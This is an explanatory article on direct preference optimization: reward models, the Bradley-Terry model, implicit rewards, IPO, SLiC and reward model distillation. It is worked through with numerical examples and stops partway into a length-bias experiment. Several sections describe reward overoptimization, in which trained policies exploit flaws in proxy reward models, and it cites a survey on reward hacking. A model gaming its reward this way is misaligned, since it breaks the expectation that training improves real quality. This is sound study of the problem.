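# Training language models to match reward model scores in direct preference optimization

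## Reward models, implicit rewards and overoptimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human judgments so that its answers come closer to the ones people prefer. Developers apply it to a model that can already write fluent text. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label showing which response is better. The older way to use such labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a separate network, the reward model, to give responses numerical scores, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO works without a separate reward model, but some later methods use one again and train the language model so that its own probabilities agree with the reward model's scores.

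### From comparisons to scores

People find it hard to grade text on an absolute scale. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried collecting numerical scores for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of RLHF to language models, but the scores were inconsistent. They asked for comparisons instead, which were almost as useful in synthetic tests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) also collected comparisons to train OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Every two responses in a ranking gave one preference pair, so a ranking of nine gave 36 pairs. Two contractors agreed on a comparison only about 73% of the time, so any method that learns from these labels has to handle noise.

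To get from comparisons to scores one needs an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 statistics paper. It gives each response y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y), and sets the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ at

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Only the difference between the scores, the score gap, enters the formula. A gap of 0 means a coin flip, a gap of 1 means that the first response wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. (The gap is the logarithm of the odds.) Adding the same number to every score for a prompt changes nothing, so the scores have no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues picked one by shifting the scores until answers written by their contractors averaged zero.

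The reward model is a network that estimates these hidden scores. Ouyang and colleagues started from a language model that they had already trained to imitate human-written answers, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. They removed the last layer, which outputs word probabilities, and had the network output a single number instead. Write y_w for the better response in a pair and y_l for the worse one. Training then minimizes the average over all pairs of

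−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

which is small when the better response has a much higher score and large when the order is wrong. The finished reward models predicted the choices of the contractors who had supplied their training data about 72% of the time, and those of other contractors about 70% of the time. That is close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with each other, and it still leaves a lot of pairs on which the score points the wrong way.

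### Reward minus a price for drifting

The next step is to train the language model against the scores. In this setting the language model is the *policy*, π(y|x): a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A frozen copy from before this training, usually the supervised fine-tuned model, serves as the *reference policy*, π_ref. The standard objective is to maximize

(average score of the policy's responses) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

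The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as the policy drifts away from the reference, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this drift. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason matters more for what follows, because the reward model's scores are not guaranteed to be meaningful on other responses.

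RLHF usually pursues this objective by trial and error: the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy a little towards the high-scoring ones. But the objective also has an exact solution, which Ziegler and colleagues already used in 2019:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

So the best policy takes the reference probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, and rescales. The rescaling constant Z(x), the partition function, is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses to the prompt. It makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the optimum, substitute π_opt into the objective for a single prompt, which becomes

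β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt)

The policy has no influence on the first term. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only if π equals π_opt.

For example, a prompt might have only three possible responses, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% under the reference policy and scores of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of about 28%, 38% and 34%. Lowering β to 0.5 weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and the probabilities become about 7%, 27% and 66%, so the least likely response under the reference policy becomes the most likely.

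For real text, the sum in Z(x) runs over every possible response, so nobody can compute it. Ziegler and colleagues approximated the optimal policy by sampling many continuations and reweighting them, to check how close PPO had come to it. At larger KL divergences, even this approximation required too much computation.

### The implicit reward and the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, got around the problem by running the formula backwards. Take the logarithm of both sides and solve for the score:

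r(x, y) = β log[π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the *implicit reward*. It requires only a response's probabilities under the policy and the reference policy, both of which are easy to compute. In the example with β = 1, the three implicit rewards are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. Each is below the true score by log Z(x) = 0.77, so the differences between them equal the differences between the true scores.

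That holds in general. Write ρ(y) for the ratio π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). For two responses to the same prompt,

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = [β log ρ(y₁) + β log Z(x)] − [β log ρ(y₂) + β log Z(x)]

= β log ρ(y₁) − β log ρ(y₂)

Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it appears twice with opposite signs and drops out. And since the Bradley-Terry model uses nothing except gaps, one can put the implicit reward gap of the policy in training where the reward model's loss had the score gap. This gives the DPO loss, again averaged over all pairs:

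−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

The direct preference optimization (DPO) loss has the same form as the loss for fitting a reward model, but it trains the language model instead. Each training step raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, most strongly for pairs whose implicit rewards are in the wrong order. The language model does not have to generate any text during training.

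Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that for every reward function there is a policy whose implicit rewards differ from it only by a constant for each prompt. This constant affects neither the preferences nor the optimal policy, so expressing rewards through a language model's probabilities doesn't limit which preferences can be represented. DPO also worked well in practice, at least on models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO beat the human-written summaries about 61% of the time, while PPO beat them about 57% of the time.

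They did leave one question open, which was whether DPO suffers from the overoptimization already familiar from RLHF. (It does, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, later found.)

### Overoptimization

Overoptimization happens when further training raises the measured or implied reward while the true quality of the responses stalls or falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Stiennon and colleagues observed it in 2020 when they optimized summarization policies against one reward model to varying degrees and asked people to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with more optimization people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's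 scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

Tracing the whole curve takes many human judgments, which are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human judges with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, treating its scores as the ground truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. Then they optimized against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

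They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score first went up and later came down, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

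best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

Here a governs the early gains and b the eventual decline, so the best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues found these forms by trial and error rather than deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-n curve using data only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is better evidence than a good fit after the fact.

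One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, the top response was a sentence about a tornado being a swirling cloud of air, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, and the gold score was back up to 0.55. Single prompts are erratic like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in the average over many prompts.

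Larger proxies and more labels both gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A policy of 6 billion parameters did not overoptimize more than one of 1.2 billion. Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they did vary the penalty, it did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy. It only made the policy stop sooner, as ending training early would. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

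Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to optimization producing responses unlike any in the proxy's training data, where the patterns the proxy learned no longer hold. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where length helps. They look to this cause because random noise alone would not normally make the gold score fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, picking responses with high proxy scores would partly mean picking responses whose noise happened to be high. The gold score would then lag behind the proxy score, but under fairly ordinary assumptions about the noise it would still rise.

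The experiment showed that overoptimization can be regular enough to measure and predict, and that it depends on the quality of the reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats these results as proof of Goodhart's law, which is too strong a conclusion from one synthetic setup with models from the GPT-3 generation. The gold model is an imperfect stand-in for people, and the experiment leaves out any error between its scores and what people want. Two reward models may also share mistakes that a person would not make.

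Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used the same design to measure how the highest attainable gold score depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and they used up to 300,000 comparisons. The score grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only about 40%. Their theory also implies that the amount of drift worth allowing grows only with the logarithm of the data. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed pool and did not train a policy, so the law has not yet been tested on a trained policy. If it holds, collecting more labels will do little to reduce overoptimization.

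Another option is to fit a reward model to the labels, score both responses in each pair with it, and train the policy until its implicit reward gap matches the score gap. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* and argue that an explicit reward model is easier to regularize and understand than an implicit one. Unlike a label, a score gap also indicates how much better one response is. But Fisch and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a reliable reward model, which has to be trained on the same noisy preference data. This model is the same kind of network as the proxies of 2022, and a policy that matches its scores will also match its mistakes. Does training on reward model scores instead of labels reduce overoptimization, or does it pass the problem to the reward model?

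## Why better-or-worse labels let implicit rewards grow without limit

Preference datasets usually contain one label for each pair of responses. The label records which response one annotator picked, but not how many other annotators would have agreed. Minimizing the DPO loss on such data amounts to assuming that they all would, so increasing the implicit reward gap between the two responses always lowers the loss, however large the gap already is.

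### The missing minimum

Suppose that 100 people did compare the same two responses, and 73 of them chose the first. With Δ for the implicit reward gap between the two, the average DPO loss over the 100 labels is

−0.73 · log σ(Δ) − 0.27 · log σ(−Δ)

This is lowest at Δ = log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Past that point, the 27 dissenting labels raise the loss faster than the other 73 lower it. With a single label the second term is missing. Only −log σ(Δ) remains, and it keeps falling however large the gap gets:

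| Implicit reward gap | DPO loss | Slope of the loss | Growth in the odds of the better response over the worse one, at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | −0.500 | none |
| 1 | 0.313 | −0.269 | about 22,000-fold |
| 3 | 0.049 | −0.047 | about 10¹³-fold |
| 10 | 0.000045 | −0.000045 | about 10⁴³-fold |

The last column follows from the definition of the implicit reward as β times a logarithm. At β = 0.1, a gap of 1 means the logarithm of the odds has moved by 10. These factors are less extreme than they look, because the probability of a long response is a product over hundreds of words. With a larger β, the model drifts less for each unit of gap, but the slope of the loss is still negative at every gap, so for every β the loss approaches its minimum only as the gap goes to infinity.

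The gap stays finite in any real training run. If gradient descent moved the gap directly at a constant learning rate, reaching a gap of 10 would take about 1,000 times as long as reaching 3. Common optimizers such as Adam and RMSProp partly undo this slowdown because they divide each step by the recent size of the gradients. The damage therefore depends on how far the policy has moved when training stops.

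In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to the Bradley-Terry model, which turns preference probabilities into log-odds. On that scale, going from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the reward gap as going from 50% to 91%, and a preference of 100% requires an infinite gap. Small samples often make a preference look certain when it isn't. If 80% of people prefer a response, the right gap is about 1.4, but three labels on that pair will be unanimous about half the time.

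The same objection applies to the reward model in RLHF, because developers fit it with the same loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that the problem does less harm there because developers regularize the reward model and in practice underfit it. This keeps its scores finite, so the KL penalty can counterbalance them. DPO skips the reward model and loses this protection. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues did not test this explanation on language models, but it is a large part of the case for bringing the reward model back.

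Why does β not hold the policy back, given that DPO comes from an objective with a KL penalty? For small gaps, the DPO loss is approximately

0.693 − Δ/2 + Δ²/8

This approximation does have a minimum, at Δ = 2, because its squared term restrains the policy. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, point out that the squared term acts like a KL penalty as long as the pairs come from the policy itself. DPO's pairs come from a fixed dataset, so the term acts less like a KL penalty as the policy moves away from that data. In a toy problem with four responses, they found that the gradients of the squared term and a true KL penalty pointed in nearly the same direction when β was large, but could point partly against each other when β was small. The approximation also breaks down at large gaps, where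 the real loss flattens out and never turns upward.

### Optima that abandon the preferred responses

Fisch and colleagues prove that an infinite gap can have a much worse result than a policy that always gives the better response. They leave out the prompts and assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate adjustable parameter for every response. Each gap can then change without affecting the others, and each pair's loss approaches zero only as its gap goes to infinity. So all the gaps are infinite at every global minimum of the DPO loss, whatever the value of β (their Proposition 1).

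Their Corollary 1 describes the policies at these minima. A gap becomes infinite only if the probability of the worse response goes to zero. The better response can have any probability above zero, however small, and all the remaining probability may go to responses that don't appear in the data.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50% under the reference policy. The dataset has one pair, in which the annotator preferred A to B. With β = 1, a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% has a DPO loss of about 0.01. Another policy gives A a probability of one in a million, B one in ten billion, and C the rest. Its loss is about 0.0001, a hundred times lower, even though it almost never produces A and almost always produces C, which nobody has judged.

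Training may not reach such a policy even though its loss is low, so Fisch and colleagues also study a very simple language model in which DPO does move toward one. The model ignores word order and has one parameter for each word, so the probability of a text depends only on how often each word occurs. Suppose its vocabulary is "the", "cat", "sat" and "dog", all equally likely at first, and it trains on one pair in which "the cat sat" beat "the dog sat". The two texts differ in only one word, so every step raises the parameter for "cat" and lowers the one for "dog" by the same amount. All 64 three-word texts start with a probability of 1.6%. Once the two parameters have each moved by 3, the probability of "the cat sat" has fallen to 0.2% and that of "cat cat cat" has risen to 75%. Fisch and colleagues prove more generally that probability shifts to texts that repeat whichever word best separates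 the winner from the loser. The preferred text loses the most probability when the two responses are nearly alike.

Fisch and colleagues argue that their assumptions are closer to practice than they look, since most pairs have only one or a few labels, and a policy has far more parameters than the dataset has pairs. But some pairs in real datasets share responses. In the InstructGPT rankings, for example, one response could appear in as many as eight pairs. This overlap alone does not keep the reward gaps finite, because they can all grow together when the labels form a consistent ranking. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this with three responses, where a beat b, b beat c and a beat c, and DPO moved all the probability to a at every strength of the KL penalty they tried. The gaps that minimize the loss are finite only when labels contradict each other. If c had beaten a, those gaps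 would all have been zero.

The assumption that every response has a separate parameter is less realistic. In a neural network, a change that lowers the probability of one bad summary also affects thousands of other summaries. This can protect the preferred responses or, as in the word-counting model, make them less likely too. The proof covers neither case. It also shows only where the loss is lowest, not where a run of a few hundred steps will end up.

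### A fixed target gap

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose a remedy called identity preference optimization (IPO). Instead of the log-odds of winning, the policy maximizes the plain probability of winning, minus a KL penalty of strength τ. A probability cannot exceed 1, so even a certain win has limited value. For a dataset of labelled pairs, this leads to the loss

(h − 1/(2τ))²

where h is the implicit reward gap divided by β. The loss is zero when h equals 1/(2τ), and overshooting costs as much as falling short. Since τ plays the part of β, every pair gets a target of ½ for its implicit reward gap. (Some later papers rescale the loss so that the target is 1.)

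With IPO, the strength of the penalty affects the optimum. Suppose the reference policy assigns equal probability to two responses and the label favours the first. DPO's optimum gives the first response 100% for any β, while IPO's gives it 51% at τ = 10, 62% at τ = 1 and 99% at τ = 0.1.

But IPO trains the policy towards the same gap, ½, for every pair. If 51% of people prefer one summary to another, the Bradley-Terry model puts the right gap at 0.04. If 99% prefer it, the right gap is 4.6. IPO therefore makes the gap too large for close preferences and too small for strong ones. NVIDIA's researchers have likewise complained that DPO ignores how much better one response is than the other.

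The constant target can even make extra evidence for an ordering reduce the gap between responses, as Fisch and colleagues show with three responses. If the data say that the second beats the first and the third beats the second, IPO sets the gap between the third and the first to twice the target. Adding a label that the third also beats the first ought to increase confidence in the order, but it shrinks that gap to one and a third times the target. This happens because the new label sets a target of exactly one for the same gap, so the best fit is a compromise.

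*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO can also leave a pair in the wrong order after perfect training. Its optimum shifts the log-odds between two responses by a constant from their value under the reference policy. If the reference policy finds the worse response 100 times as likely as the better one, and the shift is 1, the worse response is still about 37 times as likely after training. This is less of a defect than the uniform target, because any method with finite gaps will leave some pairs in the wrong order if it stays close enough to the reference policy.

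### The curves of 2024

The three-response experiments show little about how quickly problems appear in real models. Rafailov and colleagues measured this in 2024 with three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration). SLiC's loss is max(0, 1 − Δ), so it stops pushing the gap Δ wider once the gap reaches 1. They used Pythia models, which are openly available language models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and tried seven values of β for each loss and size. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model for one pass through 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

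For all three losses, the summaries' win rates rise and then fall as KL divergence from the reference policy increases. Runs with a small β mostly did best after a quarter of the data, or about 23,000 pairs, and then declined as the KL divergence kept rising. This decline began before the policies had seen any pair twice, so it differs from the usual overfitting caused by repeating examples.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, d · (a − b · log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, also fits these curves if the win rate replaces the gold score. The formula peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d fit about as well, so the data support a win rate that rises and then falls as d grows, but they don't establish this particular formula.

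IPO was the least affected. It drifted less at the same β, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with it showed little or no overoptimization. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and began to decline almost immediately under all three losses. Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models helped in RLHF, but that policy size had no such effect. In DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, which may explain the difference.

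The results for SLiC do not fit easily with the theory of infinite gaps. Its loss stops falling once a gap reaches 1, but SLiC overoptimized about as much as DPO. A finite target is therefore not enough to prevent the decline. This may be partly because even a modest gap can require a lot of drift. At β = 0.01, a gap of 1 means that the log-odds have moved by 100. A method that replaces labels with finite scores removes the infinite optimum, but it could still share whatever problem SLiC had.

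During training with DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ordered correctly was closely related to the win rate. For IPO, the better-scoring models were simply the larger ones. Someone watching only these statistics would not know when to stop training.

### Newer models

Pythia models are small and old, and Rafailov and colleagues checked only one other model, Gemma 2 2B, which showed the same pattern on dialogue data. Later experiments on stronger models found similar results. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct on the TL;DR pairs with β = 0.01. The trained model's win rate against the original was 51.8% after one pass through the data, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. This is a harsher test than the 2024 one, because the model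 saw the same labels up to four times.

The experiments in *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's dialogue dataset, with Qwen2.5-7B as the base model. As the KL divergence from the reference policy grew, DPO became steadily better at predicting human choices on held-out pairs, but its win rate against the reference policy peaked and then fell. Because the held-out predictions kept improving, memorized labels cannot fully explain the decline. Accuracy depends only on which response has the higher implicit reward, however, so it would not reveal gaps between rewards that had grown far too large. In a comparison run of RLHF, the reward and the win rate rose together throughout, though DPO had the higher win rate at the same KL divergence when that divergence was small.

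The failure can also break a model's output format, as well as lower its win rate. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) describes models that must produce audio settings in a strict format. Offline DPO with a low β broke the format, whereas a model trained by reinforcement learning on its own outputs followed it 100% of the time, even with no KL penalty.

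### When preferred responses become less likely

During DPO training, the probability of the preferred responses often falls along with that of the rejected ones. The loss permits this because it depends only on the difference between their implicit rewards. Rafailov and colleagues caution against interpreting this fall as the start of the collapse that Fisch and colleagues describe, even though it looks like it.

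Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses first, so these responses resemble samples from the reference policy. For such samples, the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the two policies differ. Any change from the reference policy, good or bad, therefore lowers the average log-probability of these samples. In the 2024 experiments, win rates first rose as the preferred responses became less likely, and fell only after their probability had dropped past a certain point.

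This explanation does not cover every case. Pipano and colleagues started from a general-purpose model that they had not fine-tuned on the preferred summaries, and the probabilities of those summaries still fell. Of the preferred summaries that became less likely during the first pass through the data, 99.63% kept falling in probability in each of the next three passes.

They then tried SquaredPO, a loss that measures drift differently, so that a small drop in a response's probability changes its implicit reward a great deal. At β = 0.01, a gap of 10 under DPO requires the log-odds to move by 1,000. SquaredPO reaches the same gap when the probability of the worse response falls to about 1/190 of its reference value. A single label still puts the optimum at infinity, but the policy has to move much less to bring the loss close to zero. The steady loss of probability nearly stopped, and only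 4.21% of the summaries that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it. The win rate against the starting model stayed between 50.6% and 51.0% through all four passes. SquaredPO thus avoided DPO's decline, but it hardly improved on the starting model, and DPO's score after one pass was, if anything, slightly higher.

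## Replacing the label with a score gap

IPO gives every pair the same finite target. Fisch and colleagues instead set each pair's target to the gap between a reward model's scores for the two responses. They call this reward model distillation, after the older technique of training one network to reproduce the outputs of another.

### The distillation loss

The loss starts from the same identity as DPO: under the optimal policy, the implicit reward gap between two responses equals their score gap. DPO uses this identity to eliminate the reward. Fisch and colleagues keep the reward and treat the identity as an equation that the policy should satisfy. With s for the score gap and Δ for the implicit reward gap, training minimizes the average over all pairs of

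(s − Δ)²

As in DPO, the partition function cancels. The order of the two responses doesn't matter, because swapping them changes the sign of both gaps, which leaves their squared difference the same.

On a single pair, a training step under either method raises the log-probability of one response and lowers that of the other. The methods scale this update differently. Apart from a shared factor of β, the scaling factor is σ(−Δ) for DPO and 2(s − Δ) for distillation. DPO's factor shrinks as the implicit reward gap Δ grows but never reaches zero. The distillation factor is zero when Δ equals the score gap s and negative when Δ exceeds it, which reverses the update and moves Δ back toward s. For a pair with a score gap of 1, the distillation factor is 2 at the start, 0 at an implicit reward gap of 1 and −4 at a gap of 3.

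The reward model can also give the rejected response the higher score, in which case distillation trains the policy to prefer that response. This may happen often, since the InstructGPT reward models got many choices wrong. Some of these reversals will correct annotators' mistakes, but others will override correct labels.

Others proposed the same squared loss in 2024. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) lists two such methods: value-based calibration, which also works on stored responses, and REBEL, which repeatedly applies the loss to responses the policy has just generated.

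### What it takes to run

In the experiments of Fisch and colleagues, the procedure has three steps:

1. Train a reward model on the labelled pairs, with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.
2. Score both responses in every stored pair once, and save the scores.
3. Train the policy on the stored pairs, with the score gaps as targets.

The second step takes little compute compared with RLHF, because a reward model can process a finished response in a single pass, whereas a language model has to generate a new one token by token. The scoring is also easy to split across machines. The third step is almost the same as DPO training, and the reward model takes up no memory during it because the scoring is already done.

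Most of the extra compute is used in the first step. Fisch and colleagues trained each reward model for 3,000 steps on 16 of Google's TPU chips and each policy for 10,000 steps on 32 chips, both at roughly 0.1 steps per second. A reward model therefore took about 8 hours and a policy about 28, so one reward model adds about 15% to the chip time. The overhead can be larger, as in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026), which trained a reward model as large as the policy. Distillation took 1.54 hours, compared with 0.92 for DPO. An iterative version of DPO, in which the policy generated new responses in each of three rounds, took 2.67 hours.

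Only the first step uses the labels. In the third step, each pair consists of two responses to a prompt and their scores, so developers can add pairs that no person has compared. For instance, they could sample a practically unlimited number of pairs from the reference policy.

Distillation also allows the reward model to be larger than the policy. In DPO the two are the same network, so a small policy means a small reward model. A distilled policy runs without the reward model, so the reward model's size affects only the compute needed for training. This could matter for overoptimization, since larger reward models did better in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

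In their own experiments, Fisch and colleagues trained their policies on the same labelled pairs as their reward models and started both from the same base model. Any gains from distillation therefore came without extra pairs or a larger reward model.

### When the minimum is the RLHF optimum

Theorem 1 of Fisch and colleagues links the loss to the standard RLHF objective. It has three conditions:

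- The reward function gives every response a fixed, finite score.
- The reference policy gives every response a probability above zero.
- The distribution of training pairs covers every prompt and every possible pair of responses to it.

Under these conditions, for any β above zero, a policy that minimizes the distillation loss over all possible policies also maximizes the RLHF objective.

At the RLHF optimum, the two gaps are equal for every pair, so the distillation loss is zero. Any policy with zero loss must have the same log-odds as the optimum between every two responses to a prompt. Since the probabilities for a prompt add up to one, these log-odds determine the probabilities, so the policy must be the RLHF optimum.

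This argument does not require the Bradley-Terry model. The scores could come from a network trained with a different loss, or from any other scoring rule, as long as they are finite. The third condition is much harder to meet, because a real dataset contains only a handful of the vast number of possible responses to each prompt. If the data contain a single pair, a loss of zero fixes only the odds between those two responses.

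The theorem does not rule out overoptimization. It shows that distillation is equivalent, at the optimum, to RLHF with the same reward model and β, and RLHF overoptimizes against an imperfect reward model, as the experiments with gold and proxy models showed. So the theorem gives no reason to expect distillation to do better than RLHF. If distillation does better than DPO, the scores must be a better guide than the implicit rewards that DPO would have learned from the same labels.

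Fisch and colleagues describe IPO as a special case of their method. If the preferred response in each pair has a score of 1 and the other has a score of 0, every score gap is 1 and the loss becomes (1 − Δ)². This is the IPO loss with τ = β/2, multiplied by β².

A response that wins one comparison and loses another would need a score of 1 in the first pair and 0 in the second, but Theorem 1 assumes one score per response. This conflict explains why, with three responses, adding a label that confirmed the order made IPO push the best and worst closer together. Scores from a reward model can't conflict in this way. The gap between the third response and the first is always the sum of the two smaller gaps, so adding that pair to the data doesn't change the optimum.

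With enough labels, IPO also avoids the problem of a uniform target. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that, averaged over unlimited labels, the IPO loss has the same minimum as a squared loss whose targets vary from pair to pair. The target for each pair is the difference between the two responses' win rates, where a win rate is the chance that a response beats a random one from the policy that produced the data. This amounts to reward distillation with the win rate as the score. The problem therefore comes from sparse data, and preference datasets are usually sparse, with one label for each pair and little overlap between pairs.

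### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the reward model gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0. The score gaps are 1 between A and B, 1 between B and C, and 2 between A and C.

Before training, the policy equals the reference policy, so all implicit reward gaps are zero. The squared errors for the three pairs are 1, 1 and 4, so the average loss is 2.

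At β = 1, the policy with zero loss has probabilities proportional to the reference probability times the exponential of the score. These products are 0.5 × 7.39 = 3.69 for A, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 for B and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for C. Dividing by their total, 4.71, gives probabilities of about 78%, 17% and 4%. The implicit rewards are then 0.45, −0.55 and −1.55. Each is 1.55 below its score, so the gaps between them are 1, 1 and 2, as required.

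With β = 0.5, the same score gaps require twice the change in log-odds, and the probabilities become 92%, 7% and 1%. With β = 0.1, they require ten times the change, and A gets 99.997%, so a policy trained to a finite target can still put nearly all its probability on one response.

Only the score gap divided by β matters, so doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β. The scale of a reward model's scores depends partly on how long it was trained, so a β that suits one reward model may be far too small for another.

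For DPO, suppose instead that each pair has one label and that the labels agree with the scores, so A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. The table compares the two losses at β = 1 as the gaps grow in proportion.

| Implicit reward gaps (A–B, B–C, A–C) | Probabilities of A, B and C | Distillation loss | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 50%, 30%, 20% | 2 | 0.693 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 78%, 17%, 4% | 0 | 0.251 |
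| 2, 2, 4 | 92%, 7%, 1% | 2 | 0.091 |
| 5, 5, 10 | 99.6%, 0.4%, 0.002% | 32 | 0.004 |

The distillation loss is as high when every gap is twice its target as it is before training. The DPO loss instead keeps falling as the gaps grow, and its optimum puts all the probability on A for any β.

DPO would also find the moderate policy if each pair had many labels, split in the proportions that the Bradley-Terry model predicts from the scores. When those labels are missing, a good reward model estimates the split from what it has learned from other pairs.

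### Where the finite scores come from

Reward models usually train on the same single labels as DPO, with a loss of the same form, so their loss doesn't keep score gaps small either. Fisch and colleagues point out that a real reward model always outputs finite scores, which rules out policies that give a response a probability of exactly zero. But the gap between two finite scores can still be far too large, and the policy will learn to match it.

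Distillation thus depends on reward models fitting their labels less tightly than DPO policies do, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues had suggested. In a relevant later experiment, Zhang and colleagues took pairs of dialogue responses from Anthropic's dataset and picked the winner of each training pair by coin flip, so there was no pattern to learn. They trained a DPO policy and a reward model on these labels for three passes, both starting from the same 1.4-billion-parameter model.

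The DPO policy memorized the coin flips almost perfectly, and its loss on real labels from held-out pairs rose. The reward model's loss stayed close to that of random guessing on both sets.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the output layers. The reward model uses about 2,000 weights to turn its last internal state into a single number. The implicit reward adds up a log-ratio for every word of the response, and the layer that produces the word probabilities has about 103 million weights. That gives DPO many more ways to separate two particular responses. But the underlying networks are the same size, and a longer run or a higher learning rate might have let the reward model memorize the labels too. Its protection against memorizing comes from the way people usually train reward models, and poor training could remove it.

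### Summaries with a length bias

Fisch and colleagues built their main experiment around a bias toward longer summaries in the data. They trained an "oracle" reward model on the TL;DR summary comparisons and used it to relabel all the pairs. They later used the same oracle to evaluate the trained policies, as Gao and colleagues did with their gold model. After relabelling, the longer summary won in 61% of pairs, counting a summary as longer if it had at least 10% more tokens (words or pieces of words).

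They then drew seven training sets of 30,000 pairs each. The longer summary won in 20% of pairs in the first set, 30% in the second, and so on up to 80%. The oracle still supplied the labels, and only the selection of pairs was skewed. A model trained on the 20% set can easily learn to prefer short summaries, even though the oracle leans towards long ones.

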